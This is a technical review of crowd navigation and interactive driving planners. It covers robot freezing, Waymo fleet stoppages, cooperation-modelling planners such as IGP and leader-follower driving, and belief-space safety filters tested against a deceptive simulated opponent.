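In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an ORCA robot among simulated pedestrians who also followed ORCA, which should suit the robot well. In scenes based on recordings of real crowds, it never collided but ran out of time in 23% of runs. It stood still in only 1.3% of time steps, and its average path was about twice as long as the best method's, so most of the lost time seems to have gone into detours.

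### Frozone: turning away before the trap closes

One remedy that doesn't require people to cooperate is to avoid places where the robot might freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) is designed to do this in crowds of up to about one person per square metre. A depth camera tracks the people ahead, and the software picks out those likely to move closer to the robot. It predicts where they will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions, called the potential freezing zone.

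If the robot's current velocity would take it into this zone and too close to someone, it turns. It takes the smaller of two turns, the one needed to leave the zone or the one towards the nearest person's current position. If it turns towards the person, it passes behind them, because they will have moved on by the time it arrives.

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues measured freezing in simulation with a single pedestrian who walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. They counted a run as frozen if the robot was stuck or oscillating for more than ten seconds. When the pedestrian started 3 metres away, all three earlier methods froze in every run, and from 4 metres they froze in 81 to 100% of runs. Frozone did not freeze in any run at either distance.

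Frozone's advantage was smaller with more people. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 10 to 40% for the other methods. Among five people in a small area, it again succeeded in 60% of attempts, while one earlier method succeeded in 70%. So a method that almost never freezes in front of one person may still fail often even in moderate crowds.

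The convex shape also covers any gaps between the people it surrounds, so the robot needs free space to go around them. Above one person per square metre, the system stops using the freezing zone and switches to a learned policy. In tests with real people, the task was easier because people generally helped avoid collisions. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

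### Learned policies and dense crowds in 2026

A navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning, usually in simulation, doesn't check whether each action is safe. Unlike a filter, it can always produce an action, but without proof that the action is safe.

Learned policies can still freeze if stopping earned enough reward in training. In simulations by Trautman and Patel, the well-known learned planner CADRL froze. Another, SARL, showed no tendency to freeze, but they considered it unfit for use because it collided too often.

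Learned policies may also depend on people's cooperation, even when this isn't stated as an assumption. Fan and colleagues say that their policy takes into account coordination between the robot and people. Zhu and colleagues tested several planners among simulated pedestrians who reacted to the robot, and then among replayed pedestrians who did not. In the second test, the success rate of CrowdAttn, a recent learned planner, fell from 100% to 55%, and SARL's fell from 78% to 24%. Almost all of CrowdAttn's failures in that test, and most of SARL's, were collisions. As with replayed traffic, these figures overstate the danger in ordinary use, but they are realistic for a small robot that people overlook.

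Zhu and colleagues' HiCrowd method uses the cooperation people already offer one another. A learned policy picks a point to follow so that the robot joins a group heading its way, and a conventional planner steers towards that point while avoiding collisions. The robot can then move through space the group has opened. HiCrowd's success rate fell only from 100% to 88% when pedestrians stopped reacting. The researchers saw no collisions or freezing in 20 trials at a crowded science museum, but a supervisor had to hold the robot's handle throughout, so visitors were also making room for a person.

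Zhang and colleagues tested much denser crowds in simulation. They trained a policy with 11 to 16 pedestrians in an area of 3 by 3 metres, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 people per square metre. The robot almost never froze, spending less than 1% of the time nearly stationary. With 21 pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs, compared with 74.8% for ORCA and 9.8% for SARL. In nearly all the remaining runs, roughly one in eight overall, it hit someone before reaching the goal.

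Another option is for the robot to ask people to move. In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) trained a simulated robot that could beep to clear its path. With 20 pedestrians it never ran out of time, whereas SARL, the same kind of planner without the beep, did so in 11.6% of runs. Its collision rate was lower than SARL's with 20 pedestrians (9.4% versus 18.4%) but higher with 15 (11.8% versus 6.4%). The simulated pedestrians always moved away from the beep if they were within range, so the experiment doesn't test what happens once people get used to it and stop moving.

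No method covered here moves a robot steadily through a dense crowd with a proof of safety. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) list dense crowd navigation and certifiable planning among the open challenges in their survey, *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*. They also name limited safety guarantees as a weakness of policies that choose actions directly. A success rate in simulation is evidence about one model of pedestrians. The pedestrians in these tests follow fixed rules or recordings and never learn how the robot behaves.

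### When stopping does harm

Freezing can cause harm as well as waste time. A car that brakes hard can be hit from behind, as in the lorry example. A stopped car can also do harm without a collision, such as when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine. If the failure set contains only collisions, that robotaxi still counts as being in a safe state. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders during an earthquake, flood or fire.

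Some disruption of this kind has already happened. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis run by Waymo, a self-driving car company, had disrupted emergency responses. Waymo's own data show that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Crash statistics don't count delays to ambulances, so both findings can be true.

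The best-documented mass stop came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. A man quoted by Fortune (2025) counted five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his flat, and his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

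Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the power cut caused a surge of requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo then told its fleet to pull over and park, and later began a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

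This account shows that a cautious rule can work for one car and fail for a fleet. A request for confirmation causes little trouble when it is rare, but the power cut made many cars send one at about the same time. The account doesn't suggest that a worst-case planner ran out of safe actions.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a firework display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, and Waymo blamed the congestion. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that the idling cars had drained their batteries and blocked traffic for hours. Here the traffic stopped the cars first, but a car can't wait indefinitely, so a fallback that is safe at first may become unsafe after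 a few hours.

Drivers also have fewer ways to resolve a standoff with a driverless car. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who was stuck behind two Waymos at a junction for 50 minutes and finally called the police.

Making robotaxis more willing to move also creates risks. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for a software update because of problems with closed motorway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic. California had banned the cars from its motorways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to drive past a moving police roadblock.

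## Counting on cooperation: planners that model how people respond

A robot that ignores people's willingness to make room will freeze in a dense enough crowd. If it instead plans on people helping to avoid a collision, it can head for a gap that hasn't opened yet.

It is hard to decide how much a planner should rely on people to avoid collisions. Trautman treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path together. Trautman rejects the simplest model, in which the planner picks a path and predicts that everyone will give way, because it assumes that the robot controls the crowd and would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. A planner that uses independent forecasts errs in the other direction, giving people priority and leaving the robot whatever space remains.

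### Interacting Gaussian processes

The model, called interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), begins with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Given where someone has been so far, it gives the most likely continuation and a spread around it. The model treats the robot's destination as an artificial measurement of its final position, with a margin of error that depends on the job, which might be half a metre for delivering plates in a cafeteria.

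The planner then multiplies these forecasts together, along with an interaction term ψ that penalises near-collisions:

p(r, h₁, …, hₙ | z) ∝ ψ(r, h₁, …, hₙ) · p(r | z) · p(h₁ | z) ⋯ p(hₙ | z)

Here r is the robot's path, h₁ to hₙ are the people's paths, and z is the observations so far. For each pair of agents at each time step, ψ contains a factor 1 − α exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them. This factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they are in the same place. Trautman set α between 0.9 and 0.99, so each time step spent in a collision cuts the weight of that combination of paths to a tenth or less. The length ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches, and Trautman matched it to the closest approach between real pedestrians.

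Finally, the planner looks for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot follows its own path from that combination. The planner repeats the calculation about ten times a second as new observations arrive.

Suppose a robot and a person are heading towards each other in a corridor, and each can only go straight or step aside. The separate forecasts give the robot a 0.7 chance of going straight and the person 0.8. If both go straight they collide, and ψ multiplies that combination by 0.05. The weights are then:

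- both go straight: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.028
- only the person steps aside: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- only the robot steps aside: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- both step aside: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

The robot steps aside. But if the person has begun to drift to one side, so that their chance of going straight is only 0.5, the weight for "only the person steps aside" rises to 0.35 and the robot goes straight. By the same mechanism, if a person won't yield and keeps coming, the observations outweigh the expected cooperation and the robot goes around them.

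The second case also shows how strong the assumption is. The person's individual forecast gave a 50% chance of going straight. Under the joint model, given that the robot goes straight, that chance is 0.0175 / (0.0175 + 0.35), or just under 5%. The drop comes entirely from ψ, not from anything the person did.

A later paper that Trautman co-wrote, *Move Beyond Trajectories* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), also criticises such models for treating a person's willingness to make room as fixed during an encounter. Someone who has already moved well out of the way may not move much further. The paper's planner, DistNav, lets this willingness change as people and robot adjust to one another. It was safer and more efficient than the other methods tested on recorded crowds and in simulation, and competitive with human walkers.

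### The cafeteria study

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested IGP at lunchtime in a Caltech dining hall. The robot had to cross 6 metres at no more than 0.3 metres per second, while overhead cameras tracked the people around it. People in the crowd had barely noticed an earlier, slimmer version, so this one was about the size of a human torso, with a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Signs at the entrances warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave.

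The 488 runs compared four planners and a group of human operators:

- Basic IGP (89 runs) used one destination per person.
- Multi-goal IGP (108 runs) also allowed for several possible destinations, such as the pizza counter or the till.
- A noncooperative planner (126 runs) used the same detailed forecasts as multi-goal IGP but no interaction term.
- A reactive planner (80 runs) drove in a straight line and adjusted only its speed.
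- Six people drove the robot by remote control (85 runs).

Trautman followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. These runs counted as unsafe. The noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as multi-goal IGP, but it also ran in denser crowds. To adjust for this, the last column below estimates how often each planner would have been unsafe in the mix of crowds that the noncooperative planner met, based on Trautman's counts for each band of crowd density.

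| Planner | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 63% | 63% |
| Basic IGP | 28% | about 42% |
| Multi-goal IGP | 19% | about 32% |

After the adjustment, leaving out cooperation roughly doubles the rate of unsafe runs instead of tripling it. These figures are imprecise because some bands contain only two or three runs for a given planner. But basic IGP still does better than the noncooperative planner, even though it forecasts individuals more crudely. This supports Trautman's view that modelling people's responses matters more than forecasting each person accurately.

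The measure has other weaknesses. The person who judged the runs had designed the method and knew which planner was running. Trautman also acknowledges that a human walking close behind the robot probably affected the crowd. Many of the noncooperative planner's unsafe runs came from the wall-hugging described earlier, because the robot could not steer precisely enough to follow walls safely.

At most densities, multi-goal IGP was nearly as fast as the human operators, who never needed an emergency stop. The reactive planner barely moved until the crowd thinned out, and it completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, modelling cooperation didn't help much. Multi-goal IGP was unsafe in all five of its runs in the two densest bands.

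### Leading the other driver

On the road, the same idea can take a more assertive form. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, developed a planner that chooses the car's actions by working out how a human driver would respond to them. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The leader moves first, the follower makes the best reply, and the leader takes that reply into account when choosing its move:

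b*(u) = argmax_b R_driver(x, u, b)

u* = argmax_u R_car(x, u, b*(u))

Here x is the current state, u is the car's steering and acceleration over the next few time steps, and b is the driver's. The driver chooses second, as the other agent does in the worst-case game, but pursues its own reward, R_driver, rather than trying to cause a collision. This reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position on the road and distance from other cars. Sadigh and colleagues estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward that best explains how people drove in a simulator.

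The doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) sets out the method in full. The model assumes that the driver can anticipate the car's plan over a short horizon and simply responds to it. Sadigh explains that the planner doesn't solve a game in which both sides try to influence each other because that would take too much computation, and people don't solve such games in everyday driving. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then replans.

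To improve a plan, the optimiser needs to know how a small change in u would change the driver's reply. At the best reply, the slope of R_driver with respect to b is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

∂b*/∂u = −(∂²R_driver/∂b²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_driver/∂b∂u

Suppose a car merges into a 12-metre gap in front of a driver in slow traffic. The car takes up u metres of the gap, including its own length and the space it keeps ahead, and the driver gives back b metres by slowing down. Let R_driver = −b² − (u − b)², so the driver dislikes both slowing down and losing space. The two second derivatives are −4 and 2, so the formula gives ½, which means the driver gives back half a metre for every metre the car takes.

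The driver ends up with 12 − u/2 metres of space. If the car must leave the driver at least 6 metres, a planner that assumes no response can take only 6 metres. The leader-follower planner can take all 12, because it relies on the driver to drop back 6 metres.

Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner with ten people in a driving simulator. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only its own driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the other condition, the researchers added a reward for a particular effect on the human driver, and the planner found ways to produce it:

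- To slow the driver down, it merged in front of them.
- To make the driver change lanes, it blocked two lanes so that they moved into a third.
- To get the driver to cross an intersection first, it backed up slightly.

All three effects were statistically significant, although real drivers didn't follow the model exactly. The study shows that a car can influence drivers in a simulator, but it didn't measure how often this put them in danger. According to the thesis, using the method on real roads would require more emphasis on safety. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) found that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated the human-driven car as a moving obstacle.

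*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent planner, BIBeR, which has no fixed leader. It starts with an independent forecast that gives each nearby vehicle several candidate paths. It then updates each vehicle in turn, including the robot car, by shifting weight towards the candidates that work best against the others' current choices. After enough rounds, this approximates a Nash equilibrium, in which no vehicle can do better by changing only its own plan. BIBeR scored 11% better than the best earlier planners on lane changes in interPlan, a simulated benchmark of highly interactive driving. It also did better on standard tests of routine driving.

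### When the expected response does not come

The main objection to these planners is that their plans are safe only if people respond as predicted. In the merging example, a driver looking at a phone doesn't slow down, and the car that took all 12 metres has left no gap. A hostile driver might speed up. Sadigh's thesis states that its model of the driver would not work well in adversarial situations.

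A small departure from the model can make a manoeuvre unsafe. In the thesis, Sadigh tested two simulated manoeuvres by searching for the most harmful thing a driver could do while still behaving almost as the model predicts. If the learned reward can be wrong by up to δ in either direction, any behaviour that scores within 2δ of the predicted response might be the one the driver prefers, because the model may have overrated the prediction by δ and underrated that behaviour by δ. The lane change became unsafe at δ = 0.11. The intersection manoeuvre became unsafe at δ = 0.025, and the cars collided at δ = 0.05.

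To find a realistic value, Sadigh asked a person to make 100 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The answers suggested a δ of about 0.1, at a confidence level of at most 74%. With that error, the lane change narrowly passes and the intersection plan fails. The search finds the worst behaviour the error allows, so it doesn't show how often drivers would behave that way.

Even when the driver does respond, the car may be exploiting their caution. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners based on game theory are making cars more aggressive, and proposes including courtesy to the human driver in the car's objective. This makes the car more considerate but doesn't guarantee safety if the driver doesn't react.

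### Contingency plans and filters

A planner can check whether people are responding as it expects. BIBeR keeps a confidence value for each nearby vehicle, which rises when the vehicle moves as the interactive model predicts and falls when the original forecast fits better. At low confidence, the planner relies mostly on the original forecast. Suppose the confidence is 90% and each new observation is five times as likely under the original forecast. The confidence falls to 64% after one observation and 26% after two. The car keeps moving during that time, so the correction may come too late. The original forecast is also not a worst-case prediction, so relying on it doesn't guarantee safety.

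The car can also test the driver before committing itself. In another experiment from Sadigh's thesis, the car edged towards a driver's lane or braked slightly to find out whether the driver was paying attention. Eight people took part, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing identified distracted drivers more accurately than passive observation did. But Sadigh reports that the probing car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or even collided with it in the simulator.

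Contingency planning makes such a retreat part of the plan. The planner chooses a shared first stage, followed by a separate branch for each response it considers possible. In the merging example, the car might nose a little way into the gap, then complete the merge if the driver slows down and drop back if not. With a probability p that the driver yields, the planner minimises

p · J(u₀, u₁) + (1 − p) · J(u₀, u₂)

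where J is the cost, u₀ the shared stage, and u₁ and u₂ the two branches. Both branches must be free of collisions. A wrong value of p can then make the car too eager or too timid, but it doesn't make the plan unsafe, as long as the driver behaves in one of the two ways considered.

Under contingency planning, the car must pass up any gap that requires immediate commitment. The other driver's response also has to become clear before the plan's branches separate, and a driver who slows down and then speeds up again fits neither branch. With five drivers who may each yield or not, there are already 32 combinations to plan for. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) extends contingency planning to games among several agents.

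Another option is to accept a small risk. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes a car that tries to persuade a human driver to let it through an intersection first. The planner must keep the chance of violating its safety constraint at or below 2%. But it calculates that chance from its model of the driver, so the actual chance may exceed 2% if the model is wrong.

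The strongest protection is a safety filter beneath the interactive planner. The cafeteria robot had a simple one, which stopped it from moving forward when a collision was imminent but let it keep turning to look for a way through. One diner worked this out and kept stepping in front of it. Stopping was an adequate fallback because the robot was slow. For faster vehicles, designers can use a worst-case filter, as Leung and colleagues did on X1.

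A worst-case filter removes much of the benefit of counting on cooperation. In the merging example, it must allow for a driver who doesn't slow down, so the car can take at most 6 metres of the gap, and less if the driver might accelerate. The interactive planner can still encourage the driver to make room from a safe distance, but it can't use the extra space until the driver has made it. In a dense crowd, the filter may cause the frozen robot problem again.

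Planners can avoid some abrupt interventions by taking the safety filter into account in advance. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), a paper on safety filters for interactive robots, cites one such "shielding-aware" planner, SHARP, by Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2022). Planning this way doesn't enlarge the safe set. To let the car take more of the gap, the designer has to shrink the bound on the other driver's actions, which requires some reason to think that this particular driver will stay within it.

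## Narrowing the worst case by inferring what a person intends

If a merging car sees the driver behind the gap slow down, it has some evidence that this driver will yield. A safety analysis can use such evidence to take a middle position between assuming the worst case and assuming cooperation. The analysis is still a game against an adversary, but the adversary can take only actions consistent with what the ego agent has observed. The certificate then depends on how well the ego agent infers people's intentions, so much of the research deals with what happens when it infers them wrongly.

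### Noticing that a model predicts badly

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave a small quadcopter a way to tell when its model of a person had stopped working. The model assumes that people walk fairly directly to a goal:

P(b | x) ∝ exp(β · Q(x, b))

Here b is the person's next step, x is where they are, and Q is higher for steps that take them to the goal more directly. If β is large, the model gives the best step a probability close to one. If β is zero, every step is equally likely. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence and use it to measure how well the model currently fits the person. The quadcopter re-estimates β after every observed step.

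Suppose a person can either keep to the direct route or veer off it, and veering scores one unit lower on Q. The chance of veering is about 5% if β is 3 and about 47% if β is 0.1. A robot that assigns 90% probability to β = 3 predicts a 9% chance of veering. That prediction rises to 27% after the robot observes one veer and to 44% after two. The robot can therefore become more careful without identifying why the person is veering.

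The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people across three set-ups and simulated a quadcopter flying among the recorded walkers. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the quadcopter had no information about. The version that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance there, while versions with a fixed high or low confidence came closer to the person and took longer to arrive.

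The planner accepts a path if its estimated collision probability is at most 1%. For speed, it uses the risk at the single most dangerous moment, which understates the risk over the whole path. Fisac and colleagues tolerate this underestimate because the robot keeps replanning. They also assume that the person doesn't react to the robot. The walkers couldn't react because their movements had been recorded beforehand.

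The set of places a person might reach depends on the confidence value, so a robot would have to recompute the set whenever that value changed. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, avoid this by computing the sets for a range of confidence values in advance. The robot then looks up the one it needs.

### Restricting the adversary's moves

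*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the worst-case game. Its safety filter for a car models a nearby human driver either as a leader, who expects the car to adapt, or as a follower, who adapts to the car. The filter estimates which model applies and how well it fits.

The filter then computes a new action bound. It takes a set of paths the driver might follow over the next two seconds and discards those with a probability below 0.001. The strongest braking, acceleration and steering on the remaining paths become the adversary's limits, and the filter looks up the safe set for those limits in a precomputed bank. If neither description fits, the paths all become about equally likely, so the filter discards few of them and the bound grows back towards the full worst case.

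Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters at a roundabout for each type of driver. With a driver who behaved as modelled, the filter overrode the planner in 4.7 time steps per encounter, down from 23.3. With a distracted driver who ignored the car, overrides hardly fell (42.1 to 41.7), because the filter detected that its model did not fit the driver and went back to assuming the worst. There were no collisions in either case.

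Two further tests show that the method needs both of its parts. Without the confidence estimate, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. When the researchers kept the estimate but used a model in which drivers ignore the car, cooperative drivers looked unpredictable, and the filter intervened about as often as the full worst-case version.

The researchers also applied the filter to 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. It flagged significantly fewer encounters as unsafe than the worst-case filter did, but it would still have forbidden some of the drivers' actions.

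A weakness of this method is that each calculation holds the current bound fixed for the whole two seconds. A car may enter a state that is safe only if the driver yields, and the driver may then stop yielding. When the bound widens in response, the car may already be outside the new safe set. The fixed bound can also make the car too cautious. When the driver's intent is uncertain, the calculation guards against every possibility for two seconds, even if half a second of watching would settle the question.

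### Putting the belief into the game

Both errors come from leaving out what the ego agent will learn during the encounter. To account for this learning, researchers sort people into types, for example by destination or by whether they are on foot. The ego agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each type. This belief changes with each observation according to a known rule, so it can be part of the state, like position or speed.

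*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) predicts a person's motion by tracking their position together with the robot's belief about what the person intends. It excludes actions that are too unlikely under that belief and treats all the others as equally possible. This makes the prediction less sensitive to a wrong starting belief, because the probabilities only determine which actions are excluded. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar analysis to calculate the shortest and longest time a robot could need to learn someone's goal.

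Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, turned this into a full game between the ego agent and an adversary. The result is a belief-space safety filter. Its equation looks much like the one for the ordinary game:

V(x, q) = min{ g(x), max_u min_{b ∈ B(x, q)} V(x′, q′) }

As before, x is the physical state, g is the margin, u is the ego agent's action and b is the other agent's action. We now add q, the belief. The other agent must choose b from the inferred action bound B(x, q), which contains every action open to at least one type whose probability is at least a threshold ε.

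The other agent's move now changes both the physical situation and the belief, from q to q′. The new belief determines which moves are available next. A type that falls below the threshold comes back as soon as its probability recovers, and the calculation accounts for this in advance. The car will therefore avoid a state that is safe now if the adversary could change the belief to a dangerous one. It can also enter a state that would be unsafe if it learned nothing more, provided it will learn enough in time.

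Setting ε to zero restores the ordinary worst case over all types. Raising it gives the car more freedom but makes it easier to discard the true type.

### A pedestrian or a Segway rider

The main example in *Deception Game* is a car approaching someone crossing the road. The car can't tell whether the person is a pedestrian, who can move forwards or backwards at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who can move only forwards but at up to 8 metres per second. Both can also drift sideways a little.

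The car infers the type from the person's speed. Its model centres each type's speeds on the middle of that type's range, which is 0 for the pedestrian and 4 metres per second for the rider. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 metres per second, the car starts at 50–50, and the threshold is 20%. If the person moves forwards at 1 metre per second, the probability of a rider falls to 27% after one observation and 12% after two. Because 12% is below the threshold, the filter drops the rider, and the highest forward speed in the bound falls from 8 metres per second to 2.

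The filter previously assumed that a person 6 metres from the car's path could reach it in 0.75 seconds. It now assumes they need at least 3 seconds, so a car that takes 2 seconds to get past can go.

But the person might be a rider who was coasting. If they now accelerate to 8 metres per second, a single observation will raise the car's estimated probability of a rider to about 98%, but by then the car may be directly in their way. In this small example, no move within the pedestrian's range can make a rider more likely, so the car can restore the dropped rider type only after a move that the proof has ruled out.

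### The inference hypothesis

The guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption, which Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. The other agent's actual action must always lie within the inferred bound, so before a person does something that only one type would do, the car must already assign that type a probability of at least ε. If this holds, and the car starts in the safe set of an exactly solved game, it can avoid the failure set whatever the person does within that bound.

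The hypothesis doesn't require the person to belong to one type throughout, because the adversary can switch between all the types still above the threshold. It also allows the person to bluff, or to learn how the car behaves. But it does assume that they stay within the ranges the designer wrote down for each type. If the only types are pedestrian and Segway rider, a cyclist still gets sorted into one of them, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The filter of Tian and colleagues can widen the bound when the fit is poor, but a belief-space filter needs a suitable type in its list.

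Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a simplified version of the crossing with five variables, small enough to solve on a grid. They ran 1,000 trials with a threshold of 0.2. When the person stayed within the inferred bound, the belief-space filter never failed, and neither did a worst-case filter that guarded against both types throughout. The belief-space filter finished in 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 for the worst-case filter. A planner that accounted for only the most likely type was slightly faster, at 4.49 seconds, but failed in 11% of trials.

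The researchers then let the person take actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05. The belief-space filter failed in 3.3% of trials, while the worst-case filter still had no failures. Since the game was solved to high accuracy, it is fairly clear that these failures come from the assumption rather than from errors in the solution.

### An opponent that hides its type

The full version of the crossing has 18 variables, including the positions and motion of the car and the person, the probabilities of the two types, and the probabilities of nine possible destinations. This is far too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks by adversarial reinforcement learning. The person was a learned opponent that tried to cause a failure, meaning a collision or the car leaving the road.

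The opponent learned to deceive the car by alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a rider. This kept the car's belief close to uniform, so the car couldn't rule out either type. In the worked example, moving forwards at exactly 2 metres per second would have the same effect, because that speed is equally likely for both.

In theory, this form of deception is less dangerous than one that makes the car drop the opponent's true type. If the car can't drop any type, it faces the ordinary worst case and loses only the extra freedom that dropping types would have given it. If it drops the true type and the opponent then acts on that type, the car is worse off, but the inference hypothesis rules this out.

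The car can also force the opponent to reveal what it is. In one run, the car deliberately turned left. To keep threatening the car, the opponent had to move in a direction that only a pedestrian could, and the car then turned right and passed in front of the opponent. This resembles the probing car in Sadigh's thesis, except that the manoeuvre comes from the safety calculation itself, which accounts for the manoeuvre's risks.

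Hu (2026) returned to this simulation in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*. Over 1,000 trials, the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3% and completed the task in 99.8%. A learned filter that considered only the physical state was safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%. The completion figures seem to include trials that ended in a failure, since the belief-space filter completed the task in more trials than were safe. In the 2023 results, which have the same safety rates, 94.1% of trials with the belief-space filter finished safely within ten seconds, compared with 15.4% for the physical-state filter.

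The more cautious filter was also less safe, which is surprising because a worst-case filter that is solved exactly never fails from a safe starting state. Its failures must come from errors in the neural networks or from starting states that were already unsafe, so the belief-space filter was safer than a flawed approximation of the worst-case filter.

The advantage also depends on the opponent. In the 2023 tests with matching safety rates, the simulator forced the opponent to stay within the inferred bound. When Hu and colleagues removed this restriction, leaving the opponent free to exploit the belief-space filter's inferences, that filter's failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4%, while the physical filter's was 8.1%. With simulated people who walked somewhat erratically towards a destination, the belief-space filter failed in 0.5% of trials and the physical one in 5.2%.

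An opponent can manipulate a modern prediction network too. In another test, the car's belief came from Motion Transformer, a neural network that forecasts the paths of road users. The learned opponent departed slightly from its expected movements, which quickly and drastically shifted the forecasts. A conventional planner that recalculated its path with each new forecast failed in every test, while the belief-space policy succeeded, though the test covered only one junction.

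*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) describes a planner that combines probing and caution without solving a game against an adversary. The planner adds a penalty for uncertainty about how a human driver will respond, which makes it worthwhile at first to try manoeuvres that reveal the driver's character. As that character becomes clear, the penalty fades and the safety margin, which starts large, shrinks. In 5,000 simulations, the planner succeeded in 94.6% of lane merges, with a collision rate of 1.2%, and in 93.2% of crossings at junctions without signals, with a collision rate of 1.4%.

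The planner can break its safety constraint by incurring a penalty, so these measured rates are not guaranteed. The analysis of its performance assumes that the driver's character stays the same during the encounter and that the planner estimates its own uncertainty correctly. A deceptive driver could undermine the second assumption by making the planner too confident in a wrong estimate, which would shrink its safety margin.

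### Certifying an imperfect filter

A learned belief-space filter can err through its neural networks or its inference, so Hu's 2026 paper replaces the proof with a statistical certificate based on conformal prediction. The method runs a ten-second simulation from each of many randomly chosen states that the filter classifies as safe, and counts the failures.

In 20,000 runs, Hu counted 438 failures, or 2.19%. Because the sample may have had unusually few failures by chance, the certified safety rate is lower than the observed one, at 97.34% or better. If the true failure rate were above the corresponding 2.66%, the chance of seeing so few failures would be at most about one in 100,000.

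The inference hypothesis did not hold in 475 of these runs, and 338 of those (71%) ended in a failure. The other 19,525 runs had 100 failures, or about 0.5%. The filter is therefore quite reliable when the person stays within the inferred bound, but usually fails when they don't.

To handle these rare cases without making the filter needlessly cautious elsewhere, Hu trained a classifier to predict, from the starting state, whether the inference would hold for the whole ten seconds. The starting states that pass form the trusted inference region. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of states and misclassified 0.92%.

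Hu then repeated the 20,000 runs, starting only from trusted states. Failures fell to 107, and certified safety rose to 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of the 107, so mistakes about the person's intent still cause nearly all the remaining failures.

The higher figure doesn't apply to the rejected states. In those states, the car must either switch to a more cautious filter certified for the state it is in or hand control to a human driver. A handover could itself be dangerous if a person is already stepping into the road.

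Both certificates hold for one fixed opponent policy, the learned adversary in the simulation. Hu argues that testing against such an aggressive opponent is still useful, because milder ones should cause no more failures. The low failure rate with people who were simply walking somewhere supports this. But a person who isn't aggressive, like the coasting rider, can still be harder for the filter to handle if their behaviour is harder to infer.

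The opponent in the first set of runs broke the inference hypothesis about 2.4% of the time. If real people broke it in 10% of encounters, and the failure rates stayed at 71% when it was broken and 0.5% when it held, the overall failure rate would be roughly 7.6%, nearly three times the certified limit.

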